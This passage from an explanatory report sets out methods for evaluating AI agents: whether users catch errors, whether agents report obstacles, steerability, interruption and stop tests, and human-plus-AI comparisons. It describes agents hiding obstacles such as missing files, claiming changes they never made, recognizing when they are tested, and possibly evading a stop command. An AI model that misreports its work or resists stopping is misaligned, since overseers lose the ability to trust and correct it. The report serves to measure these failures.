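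The small gain in accuracy, two more correct judgments, came from a drop in false alarms from two to none. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with the new display, the same number as with the original trace. Those who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new display.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people who wrongly accepted a result were 1.4 points less confident than people who rightly accepted one, but with the new display this difference disappeared. Lower confidence could prompt someone to check the result again before paying a bill or sending a report.

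Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks were partly responsible. They had added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. Any summary that relies on the trace will repeat its mistakes, and a tidy checklist may make them more convincing.

### What a study of 12 people can support

Twelve people are enough to discover that a problem exists. If a flaw in the display trips up a quarter of users, the chance that at least one of 12 will run into it is 1 − 0.75¹², or 97%. One such problem is that people accept wrong results because the plan looks sensible. Participants repeatedly described it in their own words.

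Twelve people are far too few to show which display is better. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Confirming a true effect as small as 0.18 would take around 240 people, assuming each person's scores with the two displays are moderately correlated. The interval for time includes zero, so even the faster error-finding could be due to chance. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. That rise is also one of nine effects the researchers calculated, and the calculation treats each person's judgments as independent. The result is a good reason to measure confidence in a larger study, but it doesn't establish that checklists make people overconfident.

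The participants were also better placed than most users to check the agent's work, because all of them worked in technology and had used agents before. In the controlled test, many redid the task in the browser, but several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. The agent ran on GPT-4o and later GPT-5, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

### How to plant errors in an agent's run

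The errors in the Magentic-UI studies were the agent's own. This makes them realistic, but an evaluator who relies on them can't choose which kinds will turn up. Planting errors gives more control. At least three kinds are worth including, because people need different information to find them:

- **A wrong action.** The agent copies the wrong figure or selects the wrong date. The user can find the error by comparing a step with its screenshot or source.
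- **A hidden assumption.** The agent fills a gap without mentioning it. The user has to realize that there was a choice to make.
- **A source not consulted.** The agent skips a document or stops halfway down a page. The user has to notice that something is absent.

As with single answers, the evaluator plants one error in a correct run, but with an agent the error must also carry through every later step to the final answer. Otherwise people may notice that two numbers disagree without finding the cause, which makes the test too easy. A second person then confirms that the error changes the result and that a user could find it from the trace, the sources or ordinary knowledge of the job.

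The evaluator should prepare a sound version and a faulty version of each task and show them to different participants. If the evaluator is comparing displays, every task should also appear in every display, so that no display looks better just because it had easier tasks. Participants should do some other work before they open the finished run, as users would in practice.

For each run, the evaluator records whether the person accepts the result and how long the decision takes. The person then rates their confidence and, if they rejected the result, points to the error. Asking where the error is before recording the decision would give people a reason to search again and change their minds.

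The evaluator should report the detection rate for each kind of error, along with false alarms on the sound runs. The evaluator should also average the times for found and missed errors separately, because a display can lower the overall time just by making people stop looking. The most useful confidence comparison is between users' average confidence when they missed an error and when they accepted a sound result. If the two averages are equal, users have no sense of which results need a second look.

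### Whether the agent reports its own problems

A user has much less to search for if the agent's final report mentions what failed or what it skipped. An evaluator can test this without any users, by putting an obstacle in the agent's way. For example, the evaluator can delete a file the agent needs, block a website or supply a scan with a page missing. The score is a simple share:

completeness of reports = obstacles mentioned in the final report / obstacles the agent met

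When measuring how often an agent reports an obstacle, evaluators should use the system's log of tool calls to decide which runs to include, since an agent may never reach the obstacle or may find a legitimate way around it. A mention in the middle of a long trace shouldn't count as a report, because many users read only the end.

A more capable model may do worse on this measure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, promising better results on demanding tasks. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the accompanying safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. An evaluator who looked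 only at the overall pattern would have missed the decline.

OpenAI also found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Another product built on the same models would need similar instructions and its own test.

Developers have started to test for this routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page for a test called Blocker Deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from the previous month, lists the same test and another called Broken Search Tool. A buyer still needs its own version, with the files and failures common in its work.

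The obstacles should look like ordinary mishaps, because an agent that recognizes a test may report more carefully than it does at work. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. Users' complaints are a useful check on the test results. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026), early testers of the new models described tasks that ended too early. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements, which is another reason to record the exact version.

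### The benefits office's results

The office tests the agent's reports before any clerk sees a draft. It runs the agent on 20 spare claims, each with one obstacle, such as an unreadable payslip or an offline earnings database. The drafts mention 13 of the 20 obstacles. The office then instructs the agent to list every record it could not read, and on 20 new claims the drafts mention 18. The office freezes the version for the main test only after these trials.

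The clerks then check their extra drafts, which include one planted error of each kind. The table gives the invented results.

| Planted error | Clerks who found it | Average time when found | Average confidence when missed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action: weekly wages entered as monthly | 19 of 20 | 2.8 minutes | 3.0 |
| Hidden assumption: a blank answer about a partner treated as "no" | 17 of 20 | 3.9 minutes | 4.3 |
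| Source not consulted: a second employer's wage record never opened | 12 of 20 | 4.6 minutes | 5.5 |

The clerks found 48 of the 60 errors, exactly the pass mark. They wrongly flagged 5 of the 40 sound drafts, and their average confidence in the 35 they accepted was 5.6.

The total doesn't show a serious weakness. Eight of the 20 clerks missed the unopened wage record, and they were almost as confident as clerks who had accepted a sound draft. With only 20 clerks, the true detection rate for this kind of error could be from about 39% to 78%, all below the 80% the office wants overall.

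Explaining the wages the agent did find in more detail probably wouldn't help. The office could instead list the records each claim requires and mark the ones the agent opened. The marks should come from the system's log, because an agent that forgot a record may also report that its search was complete. The office would then have to repeat the exercise with new drafts to check whether clerks find more of the missing records, and whether the marks make them less careful about wrong figures in the records the agent did open.

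## Measuring directability: requests, corrections and interruptions

To measure directability, an evaluator tests whether a request changes only what the user asked to change, whether the agent applies a correction made while it is working, and whether it stops when told to. For example, a clerk may notice that the agent never opened a second employer's wage record and ask it to add those wages to the draft. The agent might add them and change nothing else, add them but drop the housing costs, or say it has added them without changing anything. The evaluator tells participants what to ask for, so that people who would have missed the error can still test the correction.

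### Whether a request changes only what the user asked for

A pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a system that does too little from one that does what the user wanted but also does something else. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates these errors by treating a request as a movement from one point to another.

They tested language models on rewriting texts. Every text has a position on four scales from 0 to 1: how hard it is to read, how formal it is, how varied its vocabulary is and how long it is. Fixed formulas calculate the positions, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgment. The original text (the source), the text the user wants (the wish) and the text the model returns (the result) are then three points in the same space. Steering error is the straight-line distance between the wish and the result:

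steering error = √[Σ (wishᵢ − resultᵢ)²]

The researchers then split this error into two parts. Let *a* be the requested change (wish − source), *e* the error (wish − result) and *m* the change the model made (result − source). Bars denote length:

miscalibration = |e · a| / |a|²

side effects = |e − (e · a / |a|²) a| / |m|

Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or fell short of the requested change, as a share of that change. Side effects are how far the model moved at right angles to the requested change, as a share of its total movement.

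Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but just as formal. On scales for difficulty and formality, the source is at (0.4, 0.5), the request is at (0.7, 0.5) and the result is at (0.6, 0.7). The result is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.2 too formal, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. The user asked for a 0.3 increase in difficulty and got 0.2, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33. The model also made an unrequested change of 0.2 in formality, as large as the change in difficulty. The text therefore moved a total distance of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28, and the side effects are 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.71.

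When a request involves several changes, the side effects score can be high even if the model changes only what the user asked it to. For example, if a user asks for equal increases of 0.3 in difficulty and formality, and the model delivers 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 0.55 even though nothing else changed. An evaluator who wants to know how often a system alters things the user never mentioned should therefore also report results separately for the scales the request didn't mention.

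### How well models rewrote texts on request

Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and plot synopses and set 32 goals for each. Each goal called for changing three of the four scales by 0.1 to 0.7 and leaving the fourth unchanged. The researchers spread the goals evenly, so rare requests ("more formal but shorter") counted as much as common ones ("more formal and longer"). The prompts said "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Because "slightly" doesn't specify an exact amount, the researchers grouped goals and results into the same broad steps before scoring them, so the published scores aren't directly comparable with the worked example.

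The largest model in the main comparison, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking positions at random. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did slightly better than Llama, at 0.429.

Larger models were better at judging how far to go. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion version. Side effects decreased much less, and even the best model, Llama 3.3, had a median side effect of 0.718.

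Difficult writing is usually also formal, and when a request mentioned difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 tended to raise both. Its median error was 0.404 when the user wanted both to move in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions. A benchmark built from common requests would contain few that move the two in opposite directions, so it would make the model look easier to steer than it is.

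Chang and colleagues tried several wordings on the small Llama 3.1 model, including telling it not to change anything else. Some wordings reduced side effects, but none brought them close to zero. Generating four rewrites and keeping the best one worked better, cutting the small model's median error to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's score for a single attempt. However, the researchers chose the best rewrite by measuring its distance from the goal, whereas a user would have to read all four to choose one.

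They also trained the small model further, rewarding it for better scores. This experiment used only difficulty and formality, and each request changed just one of them, so its figures are lower than those above. The table shows averages.

| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
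| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for few side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

A low score for side effects means little by itself. Before training, the model had few side effects partly because it often returned the original text word for word, which happened in 135 of 1,024 cases. The model rewarded only for avoiding side effects almost eliminated them, but missed the requested change by more than the untrained model did. An evaluator therefore has to report all three measures.

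Chang and colleagues also conclude that training helped the model control difficulty and formality independently, but their evidence is weak. Before training, side effects averaged 0.216 for requests to move both in the same direction and 0.330 for requests to move them in opposite directions. After training, the averages were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap closed almost entirely because side effects increased for same-direction requests.

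Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores don't show what a buyer would get today. Chang and colleagues published their code, which makes it practical to repeat the test on a current model. A repeat should also check content, because none of the four scales measures whether a rewrite has introduced a false statement.

Developers can also steer a model by altering its internal activity while it runs, and this can have side effects just as written requests can. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models this way and tracked 67 behaviors. Changing one behavior commonly changed others, often without the reverse being true. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) presents a set of tests for such methods that scores the intended effect separately from damage to language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability.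 Evaluators could use the same categories for written requests, for example to check whether asking for a friendlier tone also makes an assistant less accurate.

### Corrections while an agent is working

Correcting an agent is harder than asking for a rewrite because the agent has already acted on the old instructions. It may have filled in forms, set filters or saved files that no longer fit what the user wants.

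InterruptBench, which Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced, tests this with 165 web tasks. The agent works on an online shop, a shop's management system, a map, a discussion forum and a site for sharing code. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 split each task into an opening request and a later message, in three versions:

- **Addition.** The opening request leaves out a detail, and the message supplies it.
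- **Revision.** The opening request contains a mistake, and the message corrects it.
- **Retraction.** The opening request includes an unnecessary condition, and the message removes it.

In every version, the opening request and the message together had to mean the same as the original task, so the original answer key still applied. The message also had to be necessary to get the right answer. The researchers checked all the messages by hand.

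To decide when to interrupt, the researchers let the agent carry out the opening request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message after 60% of those actions, and let the agent continue. An agent that had taken 20 actions, for example, would get the message after the 12th.

The main measure is a curve:

SR(k) = tasks completed within k actions of the interruption / all tasks

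The curve shows both how often an agent recovers and how quickly. With additions, Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of tasks within 10 actions of the interruption and 55% within 30. The other models' curves also flattened after about 10 actions. If current agents behave the same way, a user who sees no progress within a dozen actions of correcting one might as well start again.

In one failure, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, another place in Pittsburgh, instead. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong route. An evaluator should therefore check the state of the website or file rather than rely on the agent's claim that it made the change.

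### Why each run needs a matched run without the message

Some tasks succeed even if the agent is never told about the change. To count these, Zou and colleagues compared each interrupted run with one in which the agent received only the opening request, scoring both against what the user finally wanted. The table shows results for the strongest and weakest of the six models, as the number of tasks out of 165.

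| Model and change | Succeeded with the message | Succeeded without it | Succeeded only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, addition | 91 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revision | 89 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retraction | 85 | 50 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3, addition | 36 | 14 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3, revision | 29 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3, retraction | 32 | 21 | 10 |

Opus 4.5's results in the first column are similar for all three kinds of change, but the message raised the total by 85 tasks for revisions and only 35 for retractions. The model completed 50 of the retraction tasks without being told to drop the extra condition, perhaps because the condition often didn't affect the answer, although the researchers had tried to rule this out.

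The last column counts tasks in which the interruption may have done harm. Mistral Large 3 completed 21 of the retraction tasks without the message but failed 10 of those 21 when it received the message. Some of these failures may be due to chance, and only repeated runs with and without the message would show how many the interruptions caused.

The design also lacks a run in which the agent gets the complete request at the start. Opus 4.5 failed 74 of the addition tasks with the message. Some of those tasks may have been too hard for it under any conditions, while in others it may have been capable of the task but unable to change course. Only the second kind is a failure of directability. An evaluator with the budget for three runs per task could separate them:

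cost of changing course = success rate with the full request at the start − success rate with the change in mid-task

Interruptions also affect how much work the agent does. After additions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took less than one extra action on average but produced 671 more tokens, the word fragments used to measure and bill a model's output. Much of the extra text came from tasks that failed both with and without the interrupting message, as the agent kept planning without making progress.

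The evidence on when to interrupt is less reliable. Zou and colleagues report that stronger models do better when the message comes late and weaker ones do worse. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through to 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. For the weaker models, the table gives identical figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 at three of the four positions on all five websites, which is almost certainly a copying error. Haiku's rate for messages three-fifths of the way through is also 28% in this table but 38% in the main results for additions, so the claim about weaker models needs to be tested again.

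### What scripted interruptions leave out

The messages in InterruptBench are short, correct and necessary, and they always arrive 60% of the way through the task. A real user may write "no, the other one" without saying which, or give a correction that is itself wrong. People also interrupt when something on the screen worries them, which is more likely after the agent has made a mistake than at a fixed point. Opus 4.5 wrote the messages and was also one of the models tested, so it may have found them easier to follow than messages written by a person.

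The agent also has little to undo in these tasks. Zou and colleagues describe the interruptions as informational, meaning they add to what the agent knows without making its earlier progress worthless. A correction after the agent has sent an email or placed an order is a harder test.

In a further experiment, the agent received up to three messages per task, each correcting part of an opening request that was incomplete or wrong. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Because the messages corrected faulty requests, this rise isn't evidence that frequent interruption improves an agent's work. DeepSeek V3.1 completed one fewer task with three messages than with two, so even useful information doesn't always help.

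All six models date from 2025, so today's agents may well succeed more often. A buyer can still reuse the design with its own tasks and make it more realistic by having staff write the messages. Measuring how often users interrupt in practice requires monitoring after release.

### Stopping, undoing and keeping a correction

A stop command should work even when a correction doesn't. Measuring how well it works takes two numbers:

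stopping time = time when the agent's last action ends − time of the stop command

late actions = number of actions the agent starts after the stop command

An evaluator needs to measure both how long an agent takes to stop after a request and how many actions it takes in that time, because agents work at different speeds. An agent that acts twice a second could take ten more actions in five seconds, while one that needs ten seconds per action might take none. Even one action after the request can be serious if it sends a payment.

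The evaluator should take stop times from the system's log, because a screen may display "stopped" while a process that the agent started earlier is still copying files. If the agent can hand work to other agents, the evaluator has to check that they have stopped too. Software outside the model can enforce a stop button, whereas a typed "stop" works only if the model reads it and complies. The evaluator should test both at several points in the task, including the middle of an action.

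A perfect score from a few attempts is weak evidence that a stop command works reliably. If 20 stop commands out of 20 work, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. That many trials is feasible because a script can send the commands without any participants.

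Once the agent has halted, the user may want to restore things to how they were:

share undone = changes the user can reverse / changes the agent made before halting

To measure how well users can reverse an agent's changes, the evaluator saves a copy of the records before the run, asks a participant to undo the changes with the usual tools, and compares the result with the copy. The report should give the share of changes reversed and the time this took. It should also list the changes that nobody could reverse, because the share doesn't show how serious they are. For example, a user may reverse 19 of an agent's 20 changes (95%), but the remaining change may be a letter telling a family that their benefits have ended.

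Corrections can also wear off. An agent may use the right payslip in its next draft and go back to the wrong one an hour later:

lasting corrections = corrections still in force after n further requests / corrections that took hold at first

If each further request carries an independent 5% chance that the agent stops applying a correction, it will still apply only about 60% of corrections after ten requests (0.95¹⁰). To test for this, the evaluator corrects a fact, makes several unrelated requests and then sets a task that depends on the fact. The task is necessary because the agent might repeat the correction accurately when asked but still not apply it. The agent might also apply a correction too widely, so some of the later tasks should be ones to which the correction doesn't apply. For example, a clerk who tells the agent to ignore a duplicate payslip in one claim doesn't want it to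 ignore payslips in the next.

Developers have begun to write down requirements for human control, and these measures can help test them. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the code's overriding objective is for humans to retain meaningful control over AI. One requirement is that models must not try to evade human oversight. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft, so it is not evidence of how any current model behaves. The company planned to revise the text after a public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

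An evaluator has to turn such a requirement into events that a log can record. One possible test is to stop an agent when its task is nearly complete, when continuing would achieve the most, and count the runs in which it then takes any further action, restarts itself or passes the remaining work to another agent. The developer and the buyer would still have to agree on how many such runs are acceptable.

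### Leaving decisions to the user

A system can obey every command and still take decisions away from its users, by guessing what they want or by making choices that they should have made. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models for six behaviors that help people stay in control of their choices. The two most relevant to directability are asking about missing information and leaving important decisions to the user. The others are respecting the user's values, correcting false information, helping people learn, and not posing as a friend or professional adviser.

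For each behavior, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 simulated requests and graded their quality, and the researchers chose a varied set of 500 from the best 2,000. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the answers. Every answer starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. For example, an answer loses 4 points if it asks a question but not about the most important missing fact.

Models scored 24.2% on average for asking clarifying questions, and 12 of the older ones scored below 10%. Four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, lowered its score.

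In the tests of whether models leave important decisions to the user, a simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason for not wanting to decide alone. Most models expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. The average score was 39.2%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%.

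To check o3's scoring, the researchers had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.58 between o3 and the average human rating, and 0.32 between one person and the average of the others. o3 was thus closer to the average rating than a typical participant was, but the participants agreed only weakly with one another about how much an assistant should defer to them.

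Sturgeon and colleagues rightly don't want developers to treat the scores as targets. A user who explicitly asks for a recommendation and doesn't get one may feel less in control. The tests also consist of single messages, whereas an agent makes dozens of small choices in a row, many of which nobody would want to be asked about. A more relevant test for the benefits office would count the decisions that the office's rules assign to the clerk, and measure the share of these that the agent left open or clearly marked as its own suggestion.

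### When the instruction is wrong

An agent that follows every instruction will also follow mistaken ones. For example, a clerk might mistype a wage or tell the agent to apply an outdated rule. If a test rewards only obedience, an agent that points out the mistake will score worse than one that follows the instruction. Yet an agent that argues with its users or quietly departs from their instructions is hard to direct, even if it is often right.

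The way to test for this is to include both sound and mistaken instructions and to score what the agent does before it acts:

| What the agent does | Instruction is sound | Instruction is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Carries it out | Correct | Missed mistake |
| Asks about it first | Needless question | Justified question |
| Ignores or alters it without saying so | Failure | Failure, even if the result is right |

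A mistaken instruction should conflict with something the agent can see, such as a payslip in the file, because otherwise the agent has no grounds for questioning it. A question counts as justified only if it identifies the conflict. "Are you sure?" does not count, because it would fit any instruction. If the clerk then corrects the instruction, the evaluator measures steering error from the corrected version. If the clerk confirms it and the office's rules allow it, the agent should carry it out. Instructions that the rules forbid need a separate category, in which the agent should openly refuse.

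The evaluator can then report two rates:

mistakes questioned = justified questions / mistaken instructions

needless questions = questions about sound instructions / sound instructions

HumanAgencyBench does not measure how often a model questions users unnecessarily. Every request in its test of clarifying questions lacks something important, and every text in its test of false information contains an error, so a model that questioned everything would not be penalized for the unnecessary questions. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions, and they suggest that future work weigh the value of questions against the delay they cause.

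A simple rule is to ask when the expected saving exceeds the cost of asking:

chance of a mistake × chance that the question leads the user to correct it × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

In the benefits office, a wrong decision costs £250, and a question that takes a clerk one minute to answer costs 50p. If half of the questions about mistaken instructions lead to a correction, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.4%, which means asking about almost everything. But this threshold is only right if clerks stay equally attentive however often they are asked. Clerks who confirm dozens of sound instructions a day may start to click "yes" without reading, and then they will correct few mistakes. The office should therefore measure how often clerks correct a mistaken instruction when the agent questions it, and whether that share falls over a week.

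### The benefits office's directability results

Each of the 20 clerks asks for three corrections, one of each type in InterruptBench, while the agent is drafting. The office specifies each correction, and the clerks word it themselves.

A new rent figure should also change the total award, so the check that "nothing else changed" uses an answer key that lists every field that depends on the correction. The office also runs each claim several times without any correction to find out which fields vary anyway. The table gives the invented results.

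| Correction | Requested change made | Made with nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: include wages from a second job | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Revision: the rent is £650, not £560 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Retraction: leave out childcare costs that the claimant has withdrawn | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The agent made 51 of the 60 corrections exactly as requested, three short of the pass mark of 54. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 92%, so the agent's true rate could be above the required 90%, but the office set the pass mark in advance, so it records a fail.

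Retractions account for six of the nine failures. According to the written reasons in three drafts, the agent had removed the childcare costs, but the calculation still included them. A clerk who read only the reasons would have approved the wrong amount. In the other three, the agent removed the costs but also removed the child from the household. The office could ask the supplier to recalculate every draft from the corrected data and highlight each field that has changed since the previous draft. The office would then have to retest the updated agent.

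The stop command worked within five seconds for all 20 clerks, which meets the pass mark. But in four of the runs, the agent had already saved an unfinished draft to the claimant's record, and the clerks could not delete it. The pass mark covers only how fast the agent stops. Before release, the office would need either a way for clerks to delete such drafts or an agent that saves nothing until a clerk approves it.

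## Comparing people with AI against people alone and AI alone

Clerks who can use the agent, spot its mistakes and correct them may still make no better decisions with it than without it. To check whether decisions improve, the benefits office compares three decisions on each of its 400 test claims: the one the clerk made alone, the one in the agent's draft, and the final one the clerk made after reading the draft.

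### Why one comparison is not enough

People who just copy a more accurate AI do better than they would alone (augmentation) but no better than the AI alone (no synergy). Beating the person alone therefore doesn't show that the workflow beats the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalyzed two medical studies covering six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better on average than clinicians without it, but worse than the AI alone.

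Comparing the workflow only with the AI isn't enough either. A workflow can outperform a weak AI and still do worse than the person would have done alone, as when an expert follows the AI's bad advice.

### The two gains and the decision rule

The evaluator scores each decision as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then averages two differences over all the tasks:

gain over the person = average of (workflow − person alone)

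gain over the AI = average of (workflow − AI alone)

A small gain may be luck, so Khosravi and Huo base the verdict on a lower confidence bound for each gain:

lower bound = gain − 1.645 × s / √n

Here, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks. If the true gain were zero, the lower bound would be above zero in about 5% of tests. For each comparison, the evaluator sets a pass mark, the smallest gain worth having, and keeps the workflow only if both lower bounds exceed their pass marks. With pass marks of zero, the evaluator tests only whether the workflow beats both alternatives.

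Running several tests usually calls for a stricter standard, because each one is another chance to succeed by luck. Someone who tests 20 useless features at the 5% level and announces any that pass has a 64% chance of announcing at least one. The two-gain rule doesn't have this problem, because the workflow has to pass both tests. If the workflow is no better than the AI alone, it will pass the comparison with the AI at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass the comparison with the person too can't raise that rate. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. It needs no correction when the only claim is that the workflow beats both, but an evaluator who would announce a win over either one separately does need a correction.

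The drawback is that a good workflow can fail either comparison. If it has a 90% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing both could be as low as 80%.

### The benefits office's 400 claims

In the invented example, the clerks alone are right on 76% of claims, the agent alone on 82%, and the workflow on 84%.

| Workflow compared with | Only the workflow is right | Only the other is right | Gain | Lower bound |
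|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 56 claims (14%) | 24 claims (6%) | 8 points | +4.4 points |
| Agent alone | 20 claims (5%) | 12 claims (3%) | 2 points | −0.3 points |

The variance (s²) depends only on the claims where the two decisions differ in accuracy:

s² = share gained + share lost − gain²

For the comparison with the clerk, s² is 0.14 + 0.06 − 0.08² = 0.1936, so s is 0.44. Dividing s by the square root of 400 gives 0.022, and the lower bound is 0.08 − 1.645 × 0.022 = 0.044.

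The workflow produced 32 more right decisions than the clerks alone, twice the 16 that the office required. Even the lower bound of this gain is slightly above the 4 points at which the agent pays for itself. The clerks may add about 4 points to the agent's accuracy or slightly reduce it, and 400 claims are too few to tell whether the workflow is more accurate than the agent alone, less accurate or about the same. The office doesn't require synergy, so this uncertainty doesn't count against the agent.

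These bounds treat the 400 claims as independent, although each clerk decided 20 of them. If some clerks benefit from the agent much more than others, the office has less information than 400 independent claims would provide. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of claims per clerk and ρ is the correlation between the gains on two claims decided by the same clerk. With a correlation of only 0.05, the variance nearly doubles and the lower bound falls from 4.4 to 2.9 points. The workflow would still clearly beat the clerks, but the office could no longer be confident that the gain covers its cost. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans, likewise recommends confidence intervals that account for variation among both the people reading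 the scans and the cases.

### How many claims the office needs

Khosravi and Huo also derive the number of tasks that is enough, in a reasonably large test, to give a good workflow at least an 80% chance of passing both comparisons. The evaluator calculates it for each comparison and uses the larger number:

tasks needed = (1.645 + 1.282)² × s² / (gain − pass mark)²

The 1.645 is the 5% standard for each lower bound, and the 1.282 gives each comparison a 90% chance of passing. With pass marks of zero, the office gets:

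| Workflow compared with | Calculation | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 8.57 × 0.1936 / 0.08² | About 260 |
| Agent alone | 8.57 × 0.0796 / 0.02² | About 1,700 |

The comparison with the agent has the smaller variance, but it needs over six times as many claims because the gain is a quarter of the size and the formula divides by the square of the gain. If the true gain over the agent is 2 points, a test with 400 claims has only about a 41% chance of detecting it.

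The test also needs more claims if the gain must exceed a minimum above zero. If the true gain over the clerks is 8 points, showing that it exceeds 4 points takes about 1,040 claims. The office showed this with 400 claims, partly through luck.

An evaluator has to guess the gains and variances before the test, usually from a small pilot. If the pilot suggests a gain of 4 points and the true gain is 2, the planned test will be about a quarter of the size needed. The office could add claims after release, but if clerks had stopped recording their own decisions first, they would have to decide some claims without the agent to recover the clerk-only baseline.

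### Four ways to arrange the comparison

The formula assumes that the AI is the only difference between conditions. But people also differ in skill, improve with practice and remember cases. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, used three designs in one project because each has its own weaknesses. In the project, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without an AI system's predictions. The table also includes a design with separate groups.

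| Design | What can distort the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups work with and without AI | One group is more skilled | Assign people at random, in large groups |
| The same people do different cases with and without AI | Practice, tiredness, easier cases in one condition | Randomize the order and rotate the cases |
| The same people do the same cases twice, weeks apart | Memory of the case, people dropping out | Leave at least four weeks between sessions |
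| People decide first, then see the AI's advice | A second look, a changed way of working | Give some cases a second look without AI |

When each condition has a separate group of people, nobody carries habits or memories from one condition to another. This suits comparisons between two workflows, as in *Who Goes First?* (2022), which assigned veterinary radiologists to different ways of seeing an AI's findings. In one, the findings appeared together with the X-ray. But the researchers initially selected only 24 radiologists, and in groups that small, one or two exceptional people can shift the average.

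Using separate groups also takes far more data. To detect an 8-point gain, the office would need about 260 claims if it compared each clerk's decision with the workflow's decision on the same claim. With separate groups it would need about 850, even if all its clerks were equally skilled. If the clerks' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 6 points, chance differences in skill between two groups of ten would add a standard error of 2.7 points, which more claims would not reduce.

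How much a group gains from AI may depend on its skill. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analyzed all 227 radiologists in Moehring and colleagues' project. Their accuracy rose by an average of 0.52 percentage points with AI. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, those one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less. This association doesn't prove that skill reduces the benefit, but an evaluator who recruited only the best radiologists might well have found no benefit.

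Martin calculated each radiologist's skill from all their unaided cases except the one used to measure the gain from AI. Otherwise, if a radiologist happened to read that X-ray badly without AI, the reading would both lower their measured skill and raise their apparent gain, so less skilled people would seem to benefit more even if they didn't. The benefits office should calculate skill the same way if it wants to know whether its weaker clerks benefit most.

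In Moehring and colleagues' first design, each radiologist read 60 cases, 15 in each of four conditions: with AI only, with the patient's history only, with both, and with neither. No radiologist saw a case twice, so memory of a case couldn't affect the results. However, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* notes that this makes it impossible to compare how the same person handles the same case with and without AI.

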